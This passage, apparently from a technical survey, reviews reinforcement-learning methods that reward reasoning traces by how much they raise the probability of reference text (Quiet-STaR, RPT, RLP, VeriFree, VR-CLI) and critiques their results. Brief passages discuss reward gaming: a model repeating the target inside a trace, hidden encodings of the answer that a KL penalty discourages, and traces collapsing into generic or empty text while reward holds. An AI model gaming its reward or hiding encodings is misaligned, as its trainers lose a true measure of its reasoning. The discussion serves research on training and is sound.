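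Where dividing the summed log-probability by the number of tokens is harmless, the choice between the sum and the average depends on whether each *token* should count equally, as in pre-training, or each *example*. With mixed data, using the sum could let a few long documents dominate a batch.

### Targets with several correct wordings

All the rewards based only on a reference answer favour one wording. How much harm this does depends on whether the trace affects the wording. The log-probability of the reference splits into two parts:

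$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, z) = \log P(\text{correct} \mid x, z) + \log P(\text{this wording} \mid \text{correct}, x, z).$$

If the model uses the reference wording for one correct answer in ten, regardless of the trace, the second part is constant and cancels within the group. The log-probability advantages are then the same as if the reward counted every correct wording. The probability advantages keep their signs but shrink to a tenth of their size.

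Taking logarithms does not solve the problem that arises when traces lead to different wordings of the answer. In the earlier example with 8/5 and 1.6, the trace with the higher chance of a correct answer scores −0.22 for correctness and −0.98 for wording, a total of −1.20. The other trace scores −0.92 for correctness and 0 for wording, so its total is higher, and training teaches the model to write traces that lead to fractions.

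The conditional expectation reward addresses this by scoring the answer that the model actually gives. For an answer $a$ and a group of traces $z_1, \ldots, z_M$, it is

$$\rho(a, y) = \frac{\sum_j p_\theta(a \mid x, z_j)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_j p_\theta(a \mid x, z_j)}.$$

This is a weighted average of the reference answer's probability, in which a trace counts more if it makes $a$ likely. An answer scores well if the traces that lead to it also lead to the reference. In the circle problem, suppose that the model sometimes writes "c = 33" instead of "33", and that trace C's sign error usually leads to "35":

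| Answer | Probability after A | After B | After C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| c = 33 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 35 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The two correct wordings get the same reward, although no rule defines them as equivalent. Xiao and colleagues show this effect with the question of whether quantum physics is deterministic, for which the reference answer is "No". The model gave 16 answers in ten different wordings, and every answer that agreed with the reference received a positive reward.

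However, the reward measures association, and a wrong answer can be associated with the right one. For a counting problem with the answer 14, the model's answers of 14, 13 and 94 received rewards of 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004. The paper attributes the credit for 13 to its closeness to 14. The formula does not account for numerical distance, so a better explanation is that similar solutions lead to both answers, perhaps through an off-by-one error. If every trace already states its final answer in a fixed wording, traces that lead to other wordings give the reference almost no probability, and the reward reduces to exact matching.

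Xiao and colleagues prove that this reward, averaged over the model's answers, equals the model's success rate under exact matching. The reward can still favour other wordings because the program treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. If the program also differentiated the reward, the average update would be the same as for exact matching.

They trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and, separately, on MATH. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

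| Reward | 4B, general data | 8B, general data | 4B, MATH | 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| VeriFree | 44.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| Rule-based verifier | 47.6% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Trained verifier | 47.7% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Conditional expectation | 48.7% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| Conditional expectation and rules | 49.0% | 52.5% | 48.2% | 51.4% |

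The conditional expectation reward scores slightly higher than both verifiers on general data and about the same as the rule-based verifier on MATH. VeriFree, which has the same objective as exact matching but less noise, does better than exact matching on MATH and worse on general data. The general questions were selected by subject and difficulty rather than answer length, which may have put VeriFree at a disadvantage.

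The extra information requires more computation. With 16 traces and 16 sampled answers, scoring every answer and the reference after every trace takes 272 forward passes per question, although repeated answers need scoring only once. Training the 4-billion-parameter model took 67.4 hours, compared with 54.7 for the rules. Using only four traces to estimate the reward cut this to 55.6 hours and still gave 48.0%. The method does not solve the problem of long targets, because its reward is still an average of sequence probabilities, which approach zero as targets get longer.

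## Rewarding traces inside ordinary text

Any document can supply training examples for predictive gain. The training program picks a position, treats the preceding text as the context, has the model write traces there, and scores the true continuation. A web page of 1,000 tokens has 999 such positions, and nobody has to write a question or an answer. The target can also be short, which avoids the vanishingly small probabilities that a model assigns to long reference answers. But reasoning takes a lot of compute at every position and helps at only a few of them.

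### Where a trace can help

Zelikman and colleagues conjecture that additional thought has little or no effect on predicting most online text. If the model already gives the next token a probability of 0.99, a trace can raise its log-probability by at most about 0.01 nats. Other tokens, such as the name of a new character, are hard to predict because the text could reasonably continue in many ways, and reasoning can't determine which one the writer chose. Traces are useful where the next tokens, such as the result of a calculation, follow from the context through steps that the model cannot complete in one forward pass.

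Pre-training processes a 1,000-token page in one forward and one backward pass. Writing 16 traces of 500 tokens at every position would add 8 million generated tokens. Researchers have reduced this number by keeping traces very short, writing them only at selected positions, or using only one position per document.

### Quiet-STaR

Quiet-STaR writes short traces after every token. Zelikman and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 256-token spans from two collections of web pages, the technical OpenWebMath and the more varied C4.

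The method generates all the traces in parallel. One forward pass over the span gives a next-token distribution at each of the 256 positions, so the program can draw the first token of every trace at once. Because the traces continue different prefixes, an attention mask keeps them separate. When generating a trace, the network can use only the text before it and the trace's own earlier tokens. Each further pass adds one token to every trace. Traces of 12 tokens therefore take 12 sequential passes instead of 3,072, although the network still has to compute all 3,072 tokens. With two traces per position, it computes 24 trace tokens for every token of text.

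Learned tokens mark the start and end of each trace. Both begin with the internal representation of a dash, which often marks a pause in writing. After the trace, the mixing head, a small three-layer network, chooses a weight $w$ between the two predictions:

$$\text{mixed scores} = w \cdot (\text{scores with the trace}) + (1 - w) \cdot (\text{scores without it}).$$

Logits are the network's unnormalized scores for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the mixture into probabilities. A small $w$ protects the prediction from poor early traces but also weakens the training signal, because at $w = 0$ every trace leads to the same prediction and all the rewards are zero.

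Quiet-STaR uses teacher forcing on the mixed predictions to score several tokens ahead. It also has a prediction term, a supervised loss on the true tokens that trains the mixing head and the predictions.

The trained models answered questions from two tests without any training on them:

| Training text | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| C4 | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |

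The GSM8K scores are low because the model had to answer directly, with only its short traces to reason in. Longer traces gave higher accuracy. In a separate test, the model also wrote out eight solutions to each problem, and a majority vote decided the answer. Accuracy rose from 40.6% to 47.7%, but this is a difference of nine problems in a sample of 128.

The model also writes traces during testing, so the extra computation may account for some of the improvement. Zelikman and colleagues point to earlier work on pause tokens, which give a model more computation but contain no reasoning. Pause tokens raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA only from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered it on GSM8K. These results suggest that the content of the traces matters, although the earlier work used a different model and training procedure.

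Prediction hardly improved on average, and the gains were concentrated on difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In several runs, test accuracy fell later in training. The researchers suspect that the traces came to serve other purposes, since the training did not reward accuracy on these tests.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT; Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer traces at selected tokens. It trains on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions. To select the tokens, RPT uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to measure the entropy of the next token at each position, which is high when many tokens are plausible, and discards positions with low entropy. This removes the easy tokens, but entropy cannot distinguish a token that requires reasoning from one that is arbitrary.

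At each remaining position, a 14-billion-parameter model writes eight responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, each ending in a guess at the text that follows. The guess can cover several tokens. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the beginning of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. Variants that gave partial credit for wrong guesses or checked only the first token performed about as well.

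Dong and colleagues prefer this reward because they think a model can easily exploit the one in Quiet-STaR by repeating the target token inside the trace. But the model writes the trace before it sees the target, so it can only include the right token by guessing it. RPT rewards the same guess when it comes after the trace. The more serious risk with either reward is that the model learns to guess without useful reasoning.

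The table shows next-token accuracy on 200 held-out OmniMATH samples, for positions above three entropy thresholds.

| Model and method | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, direct prediction | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
| Original model, after a trace | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| RPT model, after a trace | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

The original model was already trained to reason, but its predictions were much worse when it wrote a trace. A likely cause is that the task was unfamiliar, since changing the prompt alone raised its accuracy from 3.0% to 6.0% in a separate test. Most of the rise in accuracy from 3.31% to 45.11% therefore probably comes from learning what the task requires. The RPT model leads direct prediction by 3 to 4 points, and even this may overstate the value of the traces, because it had trained on OmniMATH, unlike the direct predictor.

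The paper does include a model trained on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction, but it reports that model's accuracy on reasoning problems only:

| Model | Before further training | After training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| Next-token prediction on OmniMATH | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| RPT on OmniMATH | 56.3% | 58.3% |

Next-token prediction probably damaged the model's habit of reasoning at length before it answers, so the original model is a better baseline. After further training, RPT's lead over the original model is 5.6 points, or about 11 of the 200 test questions. RPT also improved accuracy from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA and from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly mathematical text and did not start from a base model that had only been pre-trained.

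### The RLP algorithm

*RLP* replaces the exact match with predictive gain, starts from base models, and does not filter tokens. At each training step, it samples 512 documents and picks one random position in each. The model is prompted to think briefly about what should come next and then continue in the same style. It writes 16 traces for each position. Each trace's gain is its improvement over the lagged copy's prediction without a trace, and comparing the gains within the group gives the advantages.

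The update uses the probability ratio between the current model and the model that wrote the traces:

$$\rho_u = \frac{p_\theta(z_u \mid x, z_{<u})}{p_{\text{old}}(z_u \mid x, z_{<u})}.$$

For each token $z_u$ in a trace with advantage $A$, training maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_u A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_u,\, 1 - \epsilon_\ell,\, 1 + \epsilon_h)\, A\big).$$

Once a token in a good trace has become more probable by a factor of $1 + \epsilon_h$, the expression stops rising and the token contributes no gradient. The lower limit does the same for tokens in bad traces that have become less probable. These limits matter when a program reuses a batch of traces for several updates, because at the first update the ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

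### Results with a small model

The main experiment applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 1 billion tokens of papers, textbooks and web data. The baseline continued ordinary pre-training on the same tokens. All the models then received the same post-training, which consisted of SFT on written reasoning followed by reinforcement learning with a verifier on MATH.

| Measure | Original model | Continued pre-training | RLP |
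|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 24.35% | 30.77% | 31.74% |
| Science, greedy decoding | 34.50% | 32.01% | 39.68% |
| Science, sampled answers | 32.11% | 29.79% | 36.67% |
| Overall | 30.32% | 30.85% | 36.03% |
| Overall after post-training | 39.34% | 39.90% | 42.51% |

In mathematics, continued pre-training did nearly as well as RLP. Most of RLP's overall lead comes from science, where continued pre-training made the model worse. On MMLU, for example, continued pre-training lowered accuracy from 50.08% to 41.95%, while RLP raised it to 56.14%. Science also counts for two thirds of the overall score, which averages the three rows above it.

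The mathematics averages appear to be wrong, since each is the sum of five listed scores divided by six. Dividing by five raises the overall scores before post-training to 31.9%, 32.9% and 38.1%, but RLP's lead over continued pre-training stays at 5.2 points.

After post-training, the lead is 2.6 points. A test of four update rates for the lagged copy gives a rough idea of the noise in such scores. The rate should make no difference, because the copy's score cancels out of the published update, but the four overall scores ranged from 38.82% to 39.54%. *RLP* interprets this as a peak at the chosen rate, though chance could easily produce a spread of 0.7 points. The 2.6-point lead is larger than that spread, although post-training may add more noise.

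### Matching the compute

The baseline in the main experiment used the same text as RLP but much less computation. For a fairer test, *RLP* applied the method to 170 million tokens from Nemotron-CrossThink, a set of questions and answers with reasoning. Including sampled tokens, this run used about 6 billion, so the baseline continued pre-training on 6 billion tokens of the same kind of data. RLP scored 43.36%, the baseline 38.04% and the original model 34.19%. One passage in the appendix gives the baseline's score as 35.60%, but that figure comes from a different run and makes RLP's lead look larger.

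The compute match is only approximate. The paper argues that it favours the baseline, because generating a token takes about $2N$ operations in a model with $N$ parameters, while training on one takes about $6N$. However, RLP both generates each trace token and trains on it, for a total of about $8N$. The budget also assumes a fixed sequence length, so it gives the baseline too much compute if many traces stop early. Neither correction clearly removes RLP's 5.3-point lead. In a separate timing test, an RLP step took 12.5 seconds and an SFT step took 5.5.

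*RLP* also compares its method with RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In the first row, both methods receive the same input text from OmniMATH, but RPT receives rewards at many more positions. In the second row, which uses Nemotron-CrossThink, both methods have the same number of rewarded tokens.

| Setting | RPT, mathematics | RLP, mathematics | RPT, science | RLP, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same input text | 47.50% | 49.62% | 35.88% | 37.07% |
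| Same number of rewarded tokens | 36.66% | 45.95% | 34.38% | 38.76% |

RLP outperforms RPT in both settings, and by a much larger margin when the number of rewarded tokens is equal. This is plausible because a small base model often guesses wrong in all its attempts, and it then learns nothing from an exact-match reward. The comparison does not show how well RPT would perform starting from the stronger model its developers used.

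### Results with larger models

The 12-billion-parameter experiment used Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, which combines transformer layers with another type of layer. RLP started from a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and used 250 million more. The baseline was the same model after 20 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training.

| Test | Baseline | RLP | Baseline, post-trained | RLP, post-trained |
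|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 70.63% | 57.19% | 62.19% | 75.00% |
| GSM8K | 72.31% | 85.98% | 94.22% | 94.90% |
| MATH-500 | 79.95% | 78.68% | 83.47% | 87.05% |
| Minerva | 22.61% | 39.48% | 40.76% | 42.78% |
| Science, sampled | 32.54% | 61.37% | 66.86% | 64.83% |
| Science, greedy | 34.51% | 57.26% | 58.91% | 64.52% |
| Overall | 42.81% | 61.32% | 65.31% | 68.09% |

RLP's overall lead over the baseline shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after post-training. Before post-training, RLP scored 13.4 points lower than the baseline on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, and slightly lower on MATH-500. AMC23 seems to be an unstable measure, since post-training lowered the baseline's score but raised RLP's by nearly 18 points. AMC23 also accounts for about two thirds of RLP's final lead in mathematics. In science, the post-trained baseline led RLP by 2 points when answers were sampled.

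RLP also raised the overall score of Qwen3-14B-Base from 60.66% to 65.00%. This model started from a much higher score than the 12-billion-parameter one and gained far less.

### How much is practice in writing traces?

Several of these results suggest that RLP partly teaches models to write a complete line of reasoning and finish with a usable answer. The pre-trained 12-billion-parameter baseline scored 25.25% on GPQA-Diamond, about what guessing among four options would give. After post-training, it scored 41.41%. The model probably had much of the knowledge before post-training but did not use it well on the test.

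An earlier checkpoint of this model, trained on 4 trillion tokens, shows the effect more clearly. It scored 11.59% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. One billion tokens of RLP raised its GSM8K accuracy from 29.56% to 81.42%, but its MMLU score rose only to 13.10%. The training probably brought out an ability the model already had, since a model is unlikely to learn that much arithmetic from predicting single tokens in general text.

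The amount of supervision supports the same conclusion. The 170-million-token runs in *RLP* took 200 steps of 512 documents, and each document supplied only one target token, so about 102,000 tokens determined all the rewards.

The choice of text also made little difference. Six sources, including academic papers, mathematics textbooks and worked problems, gave overall scores between 41.43% and 43.36%, up from 34.19%. The paper takes this as evidence that RLP can extract reasoning from any kind of text. But the same pattern would appear if the gains came from practice in writing traces, which every source provides. The paper also describes the web source as question-answer pairs from web pages, so it is less ordinary than its name suggests.

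RPT is a partial control because it also makes the model write traces but uses a different reward. On the same input text, it achieved about four fifths of RLP's improvement over the original model. A stronger control would reward traces only for their format. If that produced most of the improvement, the predictive gain would matter much less than the headline scores suggest.

Comparisons made after post-training are more informative about what RLP adds, because by then every model has practiced reasoning. They suggest an overall advantage of nearly 3 points, compared with 5 to 19 points before post-training. RLP's developers produced all of these results.

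The traces show few signs of deep reasoning. The paper reports that 50 randomly chosen traces were grammatical and relevant to the context. In its example, a news story about a school ornament competition breaks off after "The four winning classes will", and the trace predicts that the article will add a detail, perhaps about prizes or display, in a neutral tone. This may well help predict the next word, but much of it would fit any news story about a contest.

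### Generated thoughts during mid-training

Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and the final training on tasks. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses this stage to teach a smaller model to reason inside ordinary text. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, first inserts thoughts at suitable points in web and mathematics documents. Supervised training then teaches the smaller model to predict both the text and the thoughts.

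Reinforcement learning then uses a separate set of documents. The larger model marks only *where* a thought should go, and the smaller model writes the thought and a continuation. The larger model gives a reward of 1 if this continuation matches the true one well enough, and 0 otherwise. The reward depends on what the smaller model writes rather than on the probability it gives to the true text, so it does not measure predictive gain. Unlike a likelihood-based reward, a judge can accept different wording, but it must be a capable model and can make mistakes.

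The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3-8B on five reasoning tests, before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics questions.

| Mid-training | Before final stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary text | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Text with inserted thoughts | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Inserted thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 38.4% |

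Most of the final improvement comes from supervised training on the inserted thoughts. This step passes on reasoning from a much stronger model, an advantage the ordinary-text baseline lacks. Reinforcement learning adds 11.7 points before the final stage and 3.6 after it, so its benefit shrinks much as RLP's does. In runs with less supervised training, the first 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning produced nearly three quarters of the final improvement from 5,000 steps.

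Qwen3-8B-Base, a stronger starting model, gained almost nothing. The mean of its five listed scores fell from 59.0% before mid-training to 42.9% after supervised training on the thoughts, then recovered to 59.5% after reinforcement learning. The results for both models are consistent with the view that such training helps most when a model has had little practice in reasoning.

### Planning the next chapter of a novel

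Gurung and Lapata used their method, VR-CLI, to test predictive gain on fiction, where no verifier could decide whether a continuation is right. They chose 30 novels published in 2024 or later to reduce the chance that the models had already been trained on them. They split the novels into 22 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing, which gave 1,004 training chapters.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to write plans that made the true next chapter more probable under a frozen copy of itself. The synopsis it received was on average 7.4% as long as the chapter, so the plan had to supply much of the detail. For the evaluation, the frozen copy wrote a new chapter from each plan, and people who worked in creative writing compared pairs of chapters. There were 20 comparisons for each pair of methods, each judged once.

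| Alternative to the trained planner | Preference for the trained planner |
|---|---|
| SFT on chapters, without a plan | 90.0% |
| Original model, without a plan | 76.5% |
| Original model, with an untrained plan | 64.7% |

The last comparison is the most relevant, because both methods write plans and only one trains on the reward. It is also the least certain. The 64.7% figure corresponds to 11 wins in 17 comparisons with a clear preference, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The SFT model is a weak baseline because it had little training data and often repeated itself. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the benefit was smaller, and readers preferred the creativity and language of the version that wrote plans without training on the reward.

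The study also tested whether the reward tracks what readers like. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in the true chapter's perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.33 with human preference. This correlation is modest, and a plan can raise the reward considerably without making the chapter better to read. In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to generated ones.

A plan can also earn reward with advice that would suit almost any novel. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) found a lot of repetition in traces trained with VR-CLI. It therefore subtracts a weighted gain on a chapter $y'$ from a different book:

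$$r(z) = I(y, z) - \lambda\, I(y', z),$$

where $I$ is the percentage fall in perplexity that the plan brings about and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a shared reference score, the second term depends on the plan, so it does not cancel when training compares plans within a group. A plan that helps with both chapters loses some of its reward, while one that helps only with the right chapter keeps it. Training with this reward produced more varied plans. The same subtraction could show how much of RLP's gain comes from traces that respond to the particular passage, and how much from remarks like those about the ornament competition.

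## Keeping training stable and traces from collapsing

Predictive gain can give the same trace a different reward from one training step to the next, because the model that writes the traces also scores the target. A verifier, by contrast, applies the same rule throughout training. The changing reward can make training erratic. Training can also proceed smoothly while the traces shrink to almost nothing.

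### What moves during training

Training changes the trace writer, the predictor that scores the target and, in some methods, the reference. If $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$ are the rewards before and after an update, the change in average reward splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r_{\text{new}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r_{\text{old}}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r_{\text{old}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{different traces}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}]}_{\text{different predictor}}.$$

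The subscript on each average shows which version of the model writes the traces. A rising reward curve does not show whether the traces or the predictor caused the rise. Suppose the predictor memorizes the circle problem and gives "33" a probability of 0.5 after any trace. The average log-probability rises from −2.38 to −0.69 nats, although the traces have not changed. Every trace now earns the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and this problem no longer trains the writer.

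When the writer's traces change in style or length, the predictor's scores may also fall for reasons unrelated to the reasoning, because the predictor has seldom seen such text. Freezing the predictor stops it from memorizing answers, but also from adapting to unfamiliar traces or learning to use them better. A moving reference also shifts the rewards, but this shift cancels when training compares traces for the same context.

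Zelikman and colleagues had difficulty keeping training stable in Quiet-STaR, which also has to train a mixing head. When they removed the head and always predicted from the trace, the model quickly learned to ignore its traces, and accuracy on the reasoning tests did not improve. Using separate output networks for writing and predicting made training too unstable for the model to learn anything. Early trials with value functions were also unpromising because the rewards those functions had to predict kept changing. In their experience, training became less stable as the path from the trace to the prediction became more complex.

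### Clipping the probability ratio

Traces take a lot of compute to generate, so a program may use each batch for several updates. The clipped ratio in *RLP* then keeps these updates from raising a token's probability too far when its advantage is positive, or lowering it too far when its advantage is negative.

Clipping limits the ratio in only one direction, which depends on the sign of the advantage. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token from a bad trace with an advantage of −1 gets zero gradient if its probability has fallen to 0.7 times its old value. If the probability has instead tripled, the expression is $\min(-3, -1.2) = -3$, and the token gets three times its normal gradient. This correctly lowers the token's probability, but the step can be very large when the advantage is −12 nats. Clipping the ratio therefore does not replace limits on the advantages.

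It also doesn't correct an out-of-date reward. A stored predictive gain was computed with a predictor that has since changed, so it can become wrong in a way that a verifier's judgment of a correct answer does not. If several updates raise the probability of "33" after trace B from 0.10 to 0.20, the stored reward is 0.69 nats too low. Scoring the target again could fix this, and requires one forward pass per trace.

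There is little direct evidence on how much clipping helps here. The algorithm in *RLP* copies the model, samples a batch, makes one update and copies the model again. The ratio between the current model's token probabilities and the copy's is therefore exactly 1 at every update, and clipping does nothing unless the code splits a batch into several updates. Zhou and colleagues also present VeriFree using fresh traces, and add a clipped version for reusing old ones.

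### KL penalties

A KL penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. The weights in use differ widely:

| Method | KL weight | Scale of the advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian training | 0.1 | Divided by the standard deviation |
| JEPO | 0.001 | Divided by the standard deviation, then clipped |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, short answers | 0.001 | Unscaled |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, long answers | None | Unscaled |
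| VeriFree | None | Unscaled, with rewards between 0 and 1 |
| RLP | None | Unscaled |

The effect of a penalty weight depends on the scale of the rewards. If training has made a trace 50 nats more probable than it was under the original model, a weight of 0.1 gives a penalty of 5, far more than a typical standardized advantage of about 1. A weight of 0.001 gives a penalty of 0.05. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used 0.001 both for log-probability rewards, which often differ by a few nats, and for a verifier reward that differs by 90 points between right and wrong answers. The penalty was therefore much weaker relative to the reward in the verifier runs.

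Viteri and colleagues apply the penalty to the traces and also use it to discourage hidden encodings of the answer. In early work on JEPO, Tang and colleagues found that a small penalty stopped the output format from breaking down and limited drift when updates were noisy. On MATH they compared weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Larger weights gave more reward for the same distance from the starting model but kept the model closer to it, so it improved less in a fixed number of steps.

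The ablation in *RLP* favours no penalty at all:

| Test | No penalty | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 62.30% | 61.35% | 60.90% |
| GSM8K | 77.12% | 75.86% | 74.30% |
| Minerva | 22.50% | 21.50% | 20.73% |
| AMC23 | 30.31% | 28.00% | 32.19% |
| MMLU | 51.20% | 51.00% | 50.73% |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.15% | 31.58% | 30.80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 27.51% | 25.50% | 26.00% |
| Overall | 42.17% | 41.35% | 41.44% |

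The overall differences of 0.7 to 0.8 points are about as large as the spread between RLP runs that should have been equivalent, so alone they are weak evidence. The steady decline on four of the seven tests is stronger evidence. The penalty also requires extra memory and time, because a second model has to score every trace.

RLP trained without a penalty, and its perplexity on WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) fell from 5.83 to 4.48, so the model had not drifted away from ordinary language. It is unclear whether the model wrote traces during this measurement, and if it did, its predictions without traces could still have become worse. VeriFree also trained for 3,000 to 4,000 steps without a penalty. Its bounded reward may make training without a penalty easier, since no single trace can produce an enormous update.

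### Formatting and sampling

Scoring the target requires finding where the trace ends, so JEPO's prompt instructs the model to finish its reasoning with the phrase "the final answer is". Responses without the phrase are left out of the JEPO loss and get a reward of −10 in a separate policy gradient loss. Tang and colleagues found that this stabilized training, especially for the 8-billion-parameter model, which often failed to follow instructions under random sampling. The 70-billion-parameter model also became inconsistent after several passes through the data.

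They report that penalties smaller than 10 made training less stable. This is puzzling because their update uses a normalized advantage for the formatting penalty. If they normalize by dividing by the standard deviation, as they do elsewhere, penalties of 1 and 10 give identical updates. The code may handle this reward differently.

Training also became unstable when Tang and colleagues changed how they sampled traces. They normally sampled at a temperature of 1, which draws tokens with exactly the model's probabilities, and didn't exclude unlikely tokens. The REINFORCE identity assumes this kind of sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, for example, a token with a probability of 0.80 and only one alternative is drawn about 88% of the time. If the loss still uses 0.80, its gradient is wrong. This mismatch doesn't always make training diverge. RLP samples at 0.7, and tests of its lagged copy showed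 no divergence. Using the same temperature in the loss also avoids the mismatch.

Quiet-STaR deliberately samples traces at temperature 1 but computes the policy gradient loss at temperature 3, which flattens the distribution. If a token has probability 0.99 and there is only one alternative, this raises the upward gradient on its logit from 0.01 to 0.06. This lets the loss affect choices the model is almost certain about. But the traces come from the unflattened distribution, so the gradient estimate is biased unless importance weights correct it.

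### Leaving out negative rewards

Quiet-STaR applies its policy gradient only to traces that score above the average for their position. Zelikman and colleagues found that this made training more stable, though they acknowledge it may introduce some bias.

The gain in stability comes from the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit, which is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. As training makes a good token more likely, this gradient shrinks, falling to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Making a bad token less likely increases the gradient, which is 0.99 at a probability of 0.01, and the log-probability can keep falling without limit. Tokens this unlikely rarely appear in fresh traces, but one of them in a trace with a very negative reward can cause a large step.

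The three traces for the circle problem show the bias. Measured against the mean log-probability, their rewards are 1.46, 0.07 and −1.54. With negative values set to zero they become 1.46, 0.07 and 0, with a mean of 0.51. Probabilities must still add up to 1, so a trace loses probability on average if its reward is below this mean:

| Trace | Average push with all rewards | Average push without negative rewards |
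|---|---|---|
| A | 1.46 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.07 | −0.44 |
| C | −1.54 | −0.51 |

Bad traces still become less likely, but only because better ones become more likely. The update barely distinguishes trace B, which stops early, from trace C, which contains an error.

No published ablation isolates the effect of dropping negative rewards in Quiet-STaR. The closest evidence is the expert iteration of Viteri and colleagues, which also learns only from good traces. It averaged 3 points lower than the trace term with both positive and negative rewards, but ARC-Challenge accounts for nearly all of the difference. On the other four tasks, expert iteration averaged 57.4% and the trace term 57.6%. Dropping negative rewards may therefore lower scores only slightly on many tasks, though expert iteration is stricter than Quiet-STaR about which traces it keeps.

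### Where the trace meets the target

Replacing the model's answer with the reference answer can change the tokens at the boundary between the trace and the answer. In VeriFree, a text tag in angle brackets marks the start of the answer. Tokenizers often merge neighbouring characters, so the tag's closing bracket may share a token with the first character of one answer but be a separate token before another. If a program cuts the text after the bracket and inserts the reference answer, the bracket may be tokenized differently from how the model sampled it, and the update then applies to a token sequence the model did not generate.

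Log-probability rewards are especially sensitive to such errors. If the model gives an awkward boundary token a probability of one in a million, the target's score falls by 13.8 nats. This drop cancels out if it affects every trace in the group, but if it affects only one, it far outweighs the 1.39-nat difference between traces A and B.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by ending the trace just before the tag's closing bracket. No token in the standard vocabularies joins that bracket to the letter before it, so the cut always falls between two tokens. The program can also stop generating there, which avoids sampling an answer it would discard. Kwiatkowski and colleagues adopted the same cut. New special tokens would also give a clean boundary, but Zhou and colleagues expected them to harm a model that had never seen them in pre-training. Quiet-STaR uses new tokens and multiplies their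 gradients by 100 so that the model learns them faster.

### Traces that shrink to nothing

Training can be stable and still remove the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that traces became extremely short when the answers were long. The table gives average trace lengths in tokens, including a few tokens of formatting, which is why SFT without a trace counts as 5.

| Model and data | Before | Log-prob. | Mean token prob. | JEPO | Probability |
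|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 | 9 | 34 | 470 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 225 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 9 | 15 | 59 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 17 |

Mean token probability led to the same collapse, so the logarithm alone doesn't explain it. On proofs, the probability reward preserved the traces only because it was practically zero, so the model learned nothing from it. On Alpaca, where some answers are short enough to have a measurable probability, this reward shortened the traces too.

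The remaining tokens had no effect on the prediction. Kwiatkowski and colleagues scored each proof after a single trace and after averaging its probability over 32 traces. By Jensen's inequality, the two scores are equal only if every trace gives the proof the same probability. For Llama with the log-probability reward, both scores were −1.1124 nats per token. On MATH, where the traces did not collapse, averaging over 32 traces raised the score from −0.79 to −0.68. Without a trace that affects the prediction, the log-probability method becomes SFT, which explains why the two methods reached the same perplexity on proofs.

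On short-answer mathematics, the traces became shorter early in training and then recovered. With groups of 32, the final lengths were:

| Model and data | Before | 0/1 reward | Log-prob. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 327 | 321 | 299 |
| Qwen, MATH | 222 | 452 | 381 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 355 | 295 | 437 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 218 | 454 | 533 |

The early dip did not occur with the 0/1 reward or the probability reward.

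### Why short traces win at first

Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspected that longer traces scored worse at the start of training. To check, they had the untrained Llama model write 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems and measured the correlation between trace length and the log-probability of the answer. On proofs, the correlation across all traces was slightly positive, but the average correlation within each problem was clearly negative, an example of Simpson's paradox.

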